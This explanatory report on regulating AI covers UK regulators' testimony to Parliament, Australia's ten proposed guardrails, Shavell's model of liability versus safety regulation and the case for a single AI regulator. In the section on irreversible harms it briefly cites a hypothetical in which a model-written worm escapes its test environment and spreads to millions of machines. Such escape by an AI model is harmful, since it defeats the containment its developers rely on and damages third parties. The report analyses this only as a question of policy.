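# An independent AI regulator: preventative powers, expertise and oversight

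## How AI is regulated without a dedicated regulator

An AI regulator is a public body whose main legal task is to make or enforce rules on artificial intelligence. Many countries have no such body and leave AI to sector regulators, each of which covers one field, such as medicines or banking, or one matter that cuts across fields, such as privacy. These regulators deal with AI when it enters their field. For example, the banking regulator deals with it when a lender uses software to decide who gets a loan, and the privacy regulator does when a company trains a model on its customers' records. The UK works this way and is a useful case to study because a parliamentary committee questioned three of its regulators about AI in public in February 2026.

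### What a regulator does, and what other bodies do

Regulators make rules, supervise the organisations that must follow them, and take enforcement action against those that do not. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, does all of this under the Online Safety Act, the law on illegal and harmful material on the internet. The Act requires certain services to protect children from certain content, and Ofcom's guidance lists seven ways of checking a user's age. Ofcom estimates that the Act covers around 150,000 services. It supervises companies where it expects supervision to work, and can impose large fines where it does not. Some small services abroad have little reason to fear a fine, so Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to restrict access to them. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, described these powers to MPs and peers in the Joint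 Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), and acknowledged that Ofcom had not yet used its power to seek such court orders.

A ministry, led by a politician, makes policy and brings bills to Parliament. The UK's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, has worked in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade since July 2026. A regulator applies the laws Parliament passes, normally at some distance from ministers, so that no politician decides whether a particular company is fined.

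A court settles a dispute only after somebody brings it, and they usually have to pay to do so. A standards body, such as the British Standards Institution, writes technical specifications, which companies follow by choice unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory.

The newest kind of body is the AI safety institute, which tests and studies advanced AI, usually without power to compel or forbid anything. The British government founded one in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. Its staff work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and discrimination are the responsibility of other parts of government, according to a ministerial statement of February 2025 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails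 for growth* (2026) states that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release.

### From developer to affected person

Most current AI uses machine learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns in existing data to produce a statistical model that people can apply to new data. Some models do one thing, such as filtering spam. People can use or adapt a general-purpose model for many tasks. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) uses the term "foundation model" for much the same thing, but its definition also specifies that developers train the model on a very large amount of data by self-supervision. In self-supervised training, the correct answers come from the data itself. For instance, the model predicts the next word of a text, and the prediction is checked against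 the actual word.

Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it, and a software firm adapts the model into a tool that ranks job applications. Both are developers, because a developer is any organisation that builds or substantially changes an AI model or system. A supermarket chain that buys the tool and uses it to choose whom to interview is the deployer. A woman who applies for a job there and hears nothing back is the affected person, and she may never learn that software ranked her application.

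Several British laws apply to this invented case at different points. Data protection law applies to the laboratory if it used personal data in training, and to the supermarket when it feeds in the woman's application. Equality law applies most clearly to the supermarket, as an employer. Ofcom has no role, because a recruitment tool is not a communications service. Nobody has to approve the tool before the supermarket starts using it. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights described this as the general pattern: the UK laws that could apply to AI do so mainly at the point of deployment, so responsibility rests more with those who use a system than with those who designed it.

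A driver for Uber Eats, the food delivery service, could not log on to work because the company's face-recognition check, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise him. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told MPs and peers that the driver had great difficulty finding out how to complain other than by going to court, which he could not have afforded without the commission's support.

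### The UK's thirteen regulators

At least 13 UK regulators have remits that touch AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The number seems to date from 2024, when the government's science department identified 13 regulators that were to take "strategic approaches" to AI, according to Lord Holmes, a peer who argues for a new law in *the urgent need for uk ai legislation now*.

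These bodies mostly work with laws that Parliament wrote without AI in mind. Regulators call such laws technology-neutral. For example, a duty not to discriminate binds an employer equally whether a manager or a computer program picks the candidates. These laws already apply when a new product appears, but someone still has to work out what they require in each case. William Malcolm, an executive director at the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gave the committee an example. People have a right to have their personal data deleted, but an AI model cannot delete what it has absorbed in training, so the regulator has to decide which blocks and filters might come close enough to deletion.

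Four of the regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, set up in July 2020: Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. They share knowledge, run an advice service for innovators and hold events for industry and parliamentarians. Most of the thirteen regulators are not members, including the Equality and Human Rights Commission, although it joined a one-off project on fairness in AI. Breeze thought four members "about right", partly because a larger group is harder to coordinate.

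None of this is based on an AI statute. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's legislative plans, ministers promised to seek a law placing requirements on those who develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, no bill had appeared (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). In September, the minister for AI told a Commons committee by letter that the government was still examining how "existing institutions and regulatory framework" should respond, and was considering the full range of interventions (Narayan, 2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, offered MPs four principles: human control of AI at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks on how developers manage those risks, and an aim of using AI for good (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).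 The principles do not include a new regulator, though somebody would need to carry out the independent checks.

### What three regulators told Parliament

On 4 February 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, took evidence from Stephenson, Malcolm and Breeze. The committee spent much of the session establishing where each regulator's authority ends.

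The Equality and Human Rights Commission works under two acts. The Human Rights Act binds only public bodies, while the Equality Act also binds employers and service providers and gives the commission stronger enforcement powers. The commission can therefore pursue a private company whose software discriminates, but for many other harms by private companies it has to rely on other laws and the regulators that enforce them. Stephenson also thought some fields were much better covered than others. Healthcare has strong regulators that the commission can work with, but social security does not. As an example from social security, she cited the tax authority's use of AI to identify people who kept claiming child benefit after leaving the country. She said that in 63% of those cases, the people had not permanently left. Some had come home across the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland,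 and the data did not record their return.

The Information Commissioner's Office has the widest reach of the three. It can act in any part of the economy and at any stage, from the training of a model to its use in a phone app, provided that personal data are involved. Malcolm was satisfied with its powers in those cases, but was more cautious about cases that don't involve personal data, and accepted that there were "open questions around foundation models" for the government to consider.

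Ofcom regulates particular industries, including broadcasting, post and online services. It can regulate how AI is used within those industries, but not how models are built. The Online Safety Act gives it powers over search services, pornography providers and platforms where users share content. Some AI chatbots and image generators do not fall squarely into any of these groups. When the chair asked whether any harm fell outside the remit of all three regulators, Breeze said that nothing immediately came to mind, but later in the session he named false information that is legal. Ofcom has no power over it, except where the rules on protecting children apply, and he knew of no other UK organisation that regulates it. Parliament created this gap deliberately when it left material that is lawful but harmful to adults out of the Act.

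*Computer Weekly* presented a lack of resources as the greatest hurdle, but the witnesses differed on this, and it was the greatest hurdle for only one of the three regulators, the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The commission's budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to perform its legal functions. Stephenson said this amounted to a 35% cut over ten years, presumably after inflation, even though the commission had taken on extra duties. The government had promised to talk to regulators about their future capacity before its spending review, but she said it never did so with the commission.

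Ofcom, by contrast, employs around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. Breeze said that keeping up with AI was a challenge but that Ofcom had the resources to meet it. His main worry was that AI products change much faster than anyone can write legislation. Stephenson shared this worry, saying that live facial recognition came into use in 2016 and that the government was only now looking at how to regulate it. Malcolm said that his office could always do more with more resources but worked within its budget.

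Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked whether she was right that none of the three regulators could give or refuse prior approval for a new AI product, meaning permission required before anyone may release or use it. Stephenson confirmed that her commission could not. Malcolm said that organisations must consult his office about higher-risk uses of personal data, but that "we have no veto as such". Breeze did not answer directly, but he had already said that Ofcom's powers applied at deployment. He later said that Ofcom valued its work with the AI Security Institute because Ofcom itself had no powers at the earlier stage, when companies build the models. *Computer Weekly* reported that all three had answered no, which seems a fair reading.

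A regulator without a veto can still act before a product is released. Data protection law requires organisations to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data and to build privacy into their designs from the start. The Information Commissioner's Office has also run a sandbox for five years, in which companies develop a product with the regulator's advice. Malcolm counted this early work with engineers among the most effective things his office does. Most of the regulators' powers to compel companies apply after release. The commission can demand evidence when a system's results look discriminatory. New legislation is giving the Information Commissioner's Office the power to compel witnesses and to order technical reports at the company's expense. At the time of the hearing, Ofcom was investigating the social media platform X over Grok, an AI chatbot that was already available to the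 public.

### The idea of a dedicated regulator, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, and one of its three options was a new AI act with a regulator to enforce it. In 2025 it dropped that plan and chose to rely on existing laws and regulators. In the UK, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a single, independent, statutory AI regulator, and by 1 December the government had not published its reply, due by 14 November, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). In the United States, also in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill that would create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

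## Preventative guardrails and when they work better than liability after harm

A preventative guardrail is a legal duty to take specified steps before or during the use of an AI system, whether or not harm has occurred. UK data protection law already contains one such duty. Organisations must assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, and a company that skips the assessment breaks the law even if nobody is harmed. Liability applies after harm, when the person or company responsible has to pay or face punishment. The argument for a dedicated AI regulator depends heavily on guardrails, because courts already handle liability and a new body that acted only after harm would add little.

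### The borders of the definition

A law can encourage precautions and still be a form of liability. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) suggests that an AI developer should pay extra damages if it loses a lawsuit over an injury and had not employed independent experts to look for risks of that kind. This would give every developer a reason to hire experts before an injury occurs. But a developer that didn't hire them would owe nothing if it caused no injury, so this is still liability. A fine on every developer that failed to hire experts would be a guardrail, because a regulator could impose it without waiting for an injury.

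One of the guardrails in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) comes close to prior approval. It would have required every high-risk system to be assessed before going on the market, but the department left open whether the developer, an outside firm or a regulator would do the assessment. A developer that assesses its own system can release it once the assessment is done, so the duty is a guardrail. If a regulator does the assessment and can withhold certification, the duty becomes prior approval, which has its own drawbacks.

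A ban applies no matter how much care anyone takes. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans certain deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make informed decisions. A guardrail can accidentally become a ban if nobody can comply with it. The Australian proposal would have required organisations to ensure that "humans can effectively understand a high-risk AI system", yet the department acknowledged in the same document that people have only a limited understanding of how the most advanced models reach their outputs. Read strictly, the requirement would have kept those models out of every high-risk setting. The department softened it by accepting designs that let a person review and reverse the system's decisions afterwards, where live supervision is impractical.

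A company may voluntarily promise to take exactly the same steps that a guardrail would require. Australia published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard alongside its proposal so that companies could start on the steps early, but no company had to follow it. Ignoring a voluntary standard can still help lose a company a lawsuit. American courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, according to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). But this matters only if somebody has been harmed, so the standard is enforced through liability.

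### Australia's ten guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave its ten guardrails three aims: testing, transparency and accountability. Testing was to ensure that systems perform as intended. Transparency covered what organisations tell users, authorities and other companies that build or use the system. Accountability meant that someone governs and manages the risks. The grouping below is approximate because the department did not assign each guardrail to a single aim, and some serve more than one. The guardrail numbers are the department's.

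| Aim | No. | What the organisation would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 3 | Protect the system, and manage the quality and origin of its data |
| | 4 | Test the system before release and monitor it in use |
| Transparency | 6 | Tell people about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content |
| | 8 | Share information with other organisations in the supply chain |
| | 9 | Keep records that let outsiders check compliance |
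| Accountability | 1 | Set up and publish a process that makes clear who is responsible for what |
| | 2 | Identify risks and reduce them |
| | 5 | Make sure that people can control the system or intervene |
| | 7 | Give affected people a way to challenge the system's use or results |
| | 10 | Assess and certify compliance with the other guardrails |

The duties would have applied to AI in high-risk settings and to general-purpose models. The department's example of a high-risk system was software that scans CVs and determines whether a person is suitable for a job.

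Under guardrail 4, the firm would have to set measurable targets for the tool and test it against them before selling it. In the department's example of face recognition, the developer would have to measure accuracy separately for different social groups. For a recruitment tool, the firm might check whether equally qualified men and women receive similar rankings. The firm would have to keep collecting data after the sale, because a system's performance can change. The laboratory that built the underlying general-purpose model would also have to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous.

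Guardrail 8 would require the firm to give each customer, such as a supermarket, a description of the tool's training data, main design decisions, limits and known risks, along with enough guidance for staff to interpret a ranking. The firm could still protect its trade secrets. The supermarket would have to report serious failures to the firm, which could then correct the tool for all its customers.

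Guardrail 10 would require a conformity assessment before the tool went on sale, to check that the firm had met all the requirements of the other guardrails. The assessor would work from the firm's records and its published process. The firm would repeat the check periodically, and anyone who retrained the tool or changed it significantly would need a new one. In return, the firm would get a certificate it could show to the public.

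These duties are mostly about process. A firm could fulfil all of them and still sell a biased tool if its tests measured the wrong thing. The department nevertheless preferred such duties to waiting for "lengthy, often costly, litigation to shift industry practice". It argued that AI harms can spread quickly across an economy, may be catastrophic, and often affect whole groups or society at large. It also thought people harmed by AI would struggle to prove their cases under existing law.

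### Shavell's four factors

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that decide whether safety rules or lawsuits work better. The first is whether the firm or the authorities know more about the danger the firm creates. If the firm knows more, it makes sense to let it choose its own precautions and pay for any harm that results. The second is whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, and the third is whether anyone would sue it. The fourth is administrative cost, the time and money that courts, regulators and companies spend on either system.

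Liability has an advantage on the fourth factor, since nobody goes to court unless harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to check careful and careless firms alike. But lawsuits are expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the legal process costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

He had put the other factors into mathematical form in an earlier paper. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, imagines a firm deciding how much to spend on care. With slightly different letters from his, the firm picks the amount that makes this total as small as possible:

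x + p(x)·q·min(H, W)

Here x is the money the firm spends on care, and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises. H is the monetary value of the harm an accident would do, and W is the firm's assets. The model uses min(H, W), the smaller of the two, because a firm cannot pay out more than it has. The chance that the firm has to answer for the harm in court is q. The model assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under the more common rule of negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have.

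Society as a whole has a different total to minimise:

x + p(x)·H

The two totals are identical if the firm is certain to face a lawsuit (q = 1) and rich enough to pay (W ≥ H). In that case, liability alone leads the firm to take the right amount of care, and a regulator cannot improve on it. If q is below 1 or W is below H, the firm takes too little care.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. An AI system has a 2% chance of causing £1bn of harm. Its developer could cut that chance to 1% by spending £4m on testing. The developer has £200m of assets and a 50% chance of having to pay if harm occurs. The last row of the table shows a more expensive precaution with the same effect. Amounts in the table are in millions of pounds.

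| | Spending on care | Expected harm | Total for society | Firm's expected payout | Total for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 0 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| £4m precaution | 4 | 10 | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| £15m precaution | 15 | 10 | 25 | 1 | 16 |

The tests cost £4m and reduce expected harm to society by £10m, a net gain of £6m. But they reduce the firm's expected payout by only £1m, from £2m (2% × 50% × £200m) to £1m. The firm would be £3m worse off if it did the tests, so it does not do them.

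The firm's shortage of assets is a bigger problem here than its chance of escaping a lawsuit. If a lawsuit were certain but the firm still had only £200m, the precaution would save it £2m, which is not enough to make it act. If the firm could pay the full £1bn but still had an even chance of escaping a lawsuit, the precaution would save it £5m, and it would act. The standard remedy for firms that often escape lawsuits is to raise damages to H divided by q, or £2bn in this case, but that would not deter this firm any further because it already cannot pay £1bn.

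A guardrail that required the £4m of testing would solve the problem, as long as the regulator's costs and the firm's paperwork came to less than the £6m gain. But suppose the regulator misjudges the risk and orders a £15m precaution, believing that it will halve the chance of disaster from 4% to 2% and save £20m. If the real chance is 2%, the precaution saves only £10m, and society ends up £5m worse off than it would have been under liability, even if liability had not led the firm to take any precaution.

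Courts misjudge risks too. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume in their model that both courts and regulators make errors about which precautions are worthwhile, and they find that the best arrangement depends partly on how competent each institution is.

Regulators can also go wrong when they judge the average risk correctly, because they often have to set one rule for very different firms. Shavell gave an example in which accidents at different firms would cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. A regulator that cannot tell the firms apart does best to require each to spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for the safer half and too little for the more dangerous half. Liability alone did better than this uniform rule when firms had $80,000 of assets and a 90% chance of being sued, but worse when they had $60,000 and a 50% chance.

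In the first of those cases, combining regulation with liability did better still. The regulator required only $70 of care, and fear of lawsuits led the more dangerous firms to spend more than that. In the second case, liability was too weak to add anything to the rule. Shavell suggested, tentatively, that real legal systems roughly follow this pattern. If someone fells a tree onto a neighbour's garage, the law relies on a lawsuit, but it sets detailed safety rules for nuclear plants and explosives.

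### Reversible, irreversible, diffuse and untraceable harms

Suppose a shop's AI assistant overcharges thousands of customers by £30 each. The shop can find the error in its own accounts and can afford the refunds, so two of the four factors favour liability. The weak point is q, because hardly anyone sues over £30. Shavell points out that no one sues when a harm is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit, even if a very cheap precaution would have prevented the harm. The Uber Eats driver locked out of work by a face check had the same difficulty, although the company could have restored his access at any time. For harms like these, a working complaints process (guardrail 7) may be all the law needs to add, and it costs much less than a testing programme.

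Liability can sometimes deter irreversible harm. Damages cannot bring back the dead, but a company that expects to pay for deaths has a reason to prevent them. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, is suing OpenAI. It alleges that the company's chatbot encouraged him and that the company rushed the chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. The case could fail for lack of proof, but the threat of such a lawsuit is credible because the estate knows which product was involved and OpenAI could pay damages for one death. As Ramakrishnan notes, lawsuits of this kind can also reveal how a company made its decisions.

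Liability works less well when irreversible harm is also very large. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a company whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. The damage could easily exceed the company's assets, and judges sometimes limit liability that they consider enormous. Ramakrishnan adds a danger that Shavell's formula leaves out. A company that has already caused more harm than it can pay for has little left to lose, so it may take even bigger risks while the case is in court, hoping to earn enough to survive. The case for guardrails is strongest here, because they apply to a company regardless of how much it can pay.

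The main problem with diffuse harms is that nobody has a legal claim. Two days before an election in Slovakia, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader appeared to discuss having compromised the vote. If this changed the result, it harmed the whole country, but no individual voter could show a loss that a court would compensate. In the formula, q is then close to zero, so even the richest developer has almost no financial reason to take care. Guardrail 6 would have required best efforts to make AI-generated content detectable, but the department admitted that the techniques were still in development and had drawbacks. A regulator could also easily repeat the £15m mistake, because nobody can reliably estimate the damage to an election.

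Some victims never find out what happened to them. If a criminal uses AI to steal a woman's bank login, she may have no idea that AI was involved, let alone whose it was. Several guardrails would make such harms easier to trace by requiring organisations to keep records and to tell people when AI has made a decision about them. A job applicant who knows that software rejected her can at least ask questions. In these cases, a guardrail makes liability work better by raising q.

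Even a victim who knows that AI was responsible may not know which company to blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the deployer and the model's provider divide the risk between themselves by contract, but the contract gives nothing to the person harmed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive tries to deal with this by treating AI software as a product and making companies responsible for the same damage "jointly and severally" liable, so the victim can claim the whole sum from any one of them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) argues for this approach, but accepts that it could slow down smaller developers. The approach does not help a victim who cannot identify any of the companies.

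Knowledge is the hardest of Shavell's factors to apply to AI. Companies that build advanced models have most of the expertise on them, which on his reasoning favours liability. But his basic model assumes that a firm already knows how much harm it could do. With the most advanced AI, someone has to investigate to find out, and Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from doing so, because their findings could become evidence against them in court. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulation before harm is "urgently required", so that government bodies or independent experts can make sure developers investigate. California and New York have taken a step in this direction with laws that require developers of the most capable models to disclose their precautions against certain kinds of misuse.

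### The Productivity Commission's objections

The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent research and advisory body, opposed much of the 2024 proposal. Its first objection was about what to compare AI with. It argued in *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) that a self-driving car should be compared with a competent human driver, not with a world without road deaths. Similarly, an imperfect diagnostic tool may be a good choice for a remote town with too few medical staff. A rule that aims for zero risk would keep the tool out and leave patients worse off.

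Suppose the AI system in the worked example would also spare the public £3m of harm in every month of use, and that the £4m precaution delays its release by three months. The precaution now costs society £13m and saves £10m, so it is no longer worthwhile. This is a good argument for keeping guardrails quick and proportionate. It is a less convincing argument for having none, because somebody has to test the diagnostic tool to find out whether it is better than the alternative.

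The commission's other main objection was about timing. For general-purpose models, it preferred to "wait and see how the technology develops" and deal with real risks as they emerged. It argued that rules written for hypothetical harms would either miss the harms that mattered or restrict useful products for no reason. Existing law might be enough for harms that could be reversed and compensated, and in other cases competition and companies' concern for their reputations might be enough. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) identifies a similar advantage in liability, which carries less danger of overregulation because it applies only to risks that have turned into real harm.

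The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had anticipated this argument in its proposal, warning that by the time anyone can foresee a particular harm from a general-purpose model, it may be too late to prevent it. Which side is right depends on the harm. Waiting is sensible when the first cases will be small, visible and fixable, as with the £30 overcharges, but it makes little sense when the first case could be a worm on millions of machines, because there would be no minor accident to learn from first.

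Waiting for evidence also works only if someone is collecting it. The commission's objection is strongest against guardrails that prescribe particular precautions for harms nobody has yet seen, and much weaker against duties to test, keep records and report failures, because these would produce the information the commission wanted to wait for.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that some AI harms emerge only when people use a system in the real world, and that no assessment beforehand can reliably predict them. Because prevention will sometimes fail however well a regulator does its job, the paper calls for better remedies after harm.

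### Using guardrails and liability together

Much of the recent work supports using both regulation and liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, but they see several reasons to keep lawsuits. Courts can judge each case on its facts after the event, while a regulator has to keep rewriting its rules as the technology changes. An industry would also find it harder to win over many courts than a single agency. And a company that fears lawsuits may do more than the rules require. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also argues that lawsuits cannot prevent every harm and must be combined with regulation. This agreement carries a little less weight because Ramakrishnan wrote one of these works and co-wrote another. All of this work relies on legal and economic reasoning, not on measurements of how guardrails have affected the rate of AI accidents.

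Anyone who combines guardrails with liability has to decide how much following the rules should protect a company in court. *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (Farthing, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a response to the Australian proposal, recommended requiring developers and deployers to take "reasonable steps" to comply with the guardrails. The law would presume that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is liable for its effects, unless they could show otherwise, and organisations that had complied in good faith would face reduced liability. This would encourage compliance, but the more protection a company gets for meeting the minimum, the less reason it has to go further. In Shavell's example, adding liability worked better than regulation alone because fear of lawsuits led the more dangerous firms to exceed the minimum.

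Compulsory insurance is another way to deal with firms that cannot pay for the harm they might do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that it has to be compulsory because a firm has no reason to insure against claims it could never pay. In the worked example, insurance for the full £1bn would cost the developer about £10m (2% × 50% × £1bn). If the insurer cut the price to £5m for developers that did the £4m of testing, the developer would save money by testing, without a regulator having to order it.

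That depends on an insurer that can tell a careful developer from a careless one and is willing to cover the risk. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, points out that some losses are uninsurable because they strike everyone at once, and gives the example of AI financial advisers in a market crash. Losses from a worm that spread to millions of machines might be hard to insure for the same reason. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* warns that if companies had to pay for harm whether or not they were careless, many people would pay for insurance twice, once through their own policies and again through higher prices.

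## Arguments for and against a single AI regulator

A single AI regulator could take over every case involving AI, including a bank's loan software, which the banking regulator would otherwise oversee. Under Australia's more modest 2024 plan, the AI regulator would have worked alongside existing regulators and enforced duties in areas they did not cover. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether such an extra body is worth having, or whether existing regulators could do the same work with better laws and more money.

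### Australia's three options

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources saw two main weaknesses in Australian law. The law had gaps, because each regulator could act only within its own field and many duties fell on deployers alone. It was also inconsistent, because penalties and thresholds for action differed between laws. The department considered three ways to make its ten guardrails compulsory.

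One option was to amend each sector's law. Government agencies would review the laws they were responsible for and add any missing guardrails. Businesses already knew these laws, a firm that worked in one sector would avoid duplicate rules, and the government could learn as it went. But agencies might define AI differently, or delay the work because they had other priorities or too little technical skill. Guardrails before release would be possible only in sectors whose laws already allowed duties of that kind, as the law on medicines and medical devices does. The department thought this approach would need strong central coordination and perhaps further legislation.

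Another option was a framework law, which would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, for other laws to refer to. Australia's Regulatory Powers (Standard Provisions) Act 2014 already works this way, with standard monitoring, investigation and enforcement powers that other acts can adopt. A framework law would make definitions consistent, but the guardrails would have no force in a sector until that sector's own law referred to them. Existing regulators would then enforce them with their existing powers. If a sector's law did not cover developers, the framework law would not cover them either.

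The most ambitious option was an AI act that applied directly to developers and deployers, with an independent regulator to enforce it where no one else did. The department left open whether this would be a new body or an existing regulator with wider powers. It modelled the option on a Canadian bill, which left out AI in medical devices because another law already covered them. The Australian act could similarly have not applied where a sector law was at least as strict. The Canadian bill lapsed without becoming law when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

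| | Amend each sector's law | Framework law | AI act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the guardrails appear | In each sector's law | In one law that other laws refer to | In one law that applies directly |
| Who enforces them | Existing regulators | Existing regulators | An AI regulator in the gaps, existing regulators elsewhere |
| Whether they reach developers | Only where the sector's law already does | Only where the sector's law already does | Yes |
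| Main drawbacks | Slow and uneven | Existing gaps in powers remain | Possible duplication, and the cost of setting up a regulator |

Suppose a software firm sells the same scoring tool to a bank, which uses it on loan applicants, and to a supermarket, which uses it on job applicants. If Parliament amended each sector's law separately, the bank might have to test the tool years before the supermarket did. A framework law would give both the same definition of high-risk AI once Parliament had amended both sectors' laws, but the software firm might still have no legal obligations. An AI act would require the firm to test the tool before selling it. The bank would continue to answer to the financial regulators if financial law was strict enough.

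The department said the AI act would provide the fullest coverage and the most consistent enforcement. It also expected the regulator to build expertise that other regulators could use. Its only comment on cost was that identifying or establishing the right regulator "would take resources and time", and it estimated neither. It believed that "good legislative design" could limit duplication, but the act's critics doubted this.

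### The decision of December 2025

In December 2025 the Australian government published a National AI Plan that dropped the mandatory guardrails. The government would instead rely on existing laws and regulators and spend A$29.9m on an AI safety institute, which would test advanced systems and advise regulators but have no power over companies. The plan matched none of the three options, which had all assumed that the guardrails would be compulsory in some form.

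The decision also separated two jobs that the AI act would have given to one body, leaving the institute to build expertise and nobody to enforce the guardrails.

This was close to what the Productivity Commission had advised in 2024. The commission said the government should first check whether existing laws and regulators already handle each risk from AI well enough. If they don't, the government should clarify or amend the laws and give the regulators money and training. It should write new regulation only if that fails and the benefits exceed the costs.

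The commission concluded that its approach "rules out option 3", the AI act, but the approach alone does not support that conclusion. Its steps put new regulation last without excluding it, and the department had already given reasons to think that amending existing laws would not reach developers. To rule out the act, the commission also had to argue that the act would do more harm than the gaps it filled.

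### The argument in premises

The case for a single regulator, as its supporters make it in Australia and the UK, comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Some harms from AI fall outside every regulator's remit, or between two remits.
2. Existing duties fall mainly on deployers, although developers are often better placed to prevent harm.
3. Few regulators can test a system, or stop it, before its release.
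4. People with the skill to examine advanced AI are scarce, and a country gets more from them if they work together.
5. Therefore, a country should have a single AI regulator.

These premises support a single regulator only if the gaps in regulation are similar enough, and depend enough on the same skills, for one body to fill them better than several could. Supporters rarely state this assumption. Without it, a parliament could accept that remits have gaps, that developers escape regulation and that regulators act too late, and still give the missing powers to the regulators it already has. Scarce skill is a reason to bring experts together, but they could work in an institute with no powers.

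### Gaps between remits and the Productivity Commission's objection

The UK's regulation of AI has gaps. In October 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the UK had few rules on AI development and no regulator for recruitment or much of the public sector. The woman whose job application went into a supermarket's ranking tool can appeal to equality and data protection law, but no regulator is responsible for supervising how companies recruit.

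The Productivity Commission feared the opposite problem of too many rules covering the same conduct. It expected an AI act to overlap with existing laws, and thought courts would have to settle where the act applied. A ruling in a competition case might not carry over to healthcare or consumer protection. Businesses would face years of uncertainty, whereas courts have already tested many existing rules. The commission also wanted the law to treat different technologies alike. If a lender unfairly refuses someone a loan, the harm is much the same whether a person or a program made the decision.

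A bank covered by two regulators does some paperwork twice and may receive conflicting instructions, but if no regulator covers a recruiter, nobody checks its software. Overlap is therefore better than a gap when the possible harm is serious, and worse when it is small. The Australian plan to let strict sector laws take precedence would have reduced overlap, although somebody would still have had to decide which laws were strict enough.

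The commission's alternative, amending the law wherever a gap appears, works when people can see the gap. Parliament could, for example, make an existing body responsible for recruitment software next year. But the approach works less well when the same fault appears in several sectors at once. If a general-purpose model gave worse answers to people who write in imperfect English, and a bank, a hospital and a recruiter had all built products on it, each sector's regulator might see a handful of odd complaints and treat them as a local problem. A body that received reports from all three sectors would have a better chance of tracing the fault to the model.

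This problem can also arise within a single sector. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, financial services and markets, described in *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) how firms that use similar models or data may all make the same trade at once. Each firm might reasonably judge its own system to be low-risk, even though together the systems could make a market crash worse. A financial regulator is well placed to notice this among financial firms, but has no particular reason to look for the same pattern in hospitals.

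Some gaps in regulation are deliberate, such as the one the UK Parliament left in the Online Safety Act for information that is false but legal. An AI regulator with a general duty to fill gaps might take on work that Parliament had decided nobody should do.

Lord Harper, a Conservative peer and former minister, told the House of Lords in June 2026 that he did not support a single AI regulator. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he wanted existing regulators to adopt a set of principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. His party had taken this approach in government. It lets each regulator fit the principles to its own field, but it does not cover fields that have no regulator.

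### Developers, deployers and ASIC's objection

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. These organisations are often smaller than the developers and know less about how the systems work. The supermarket cannot inspect the data behind its recruitment tool and has little power to renegotiate its contract with a large developer. Its best option may be to stop using the tool, but that would not protect people applying to other companies that use it.

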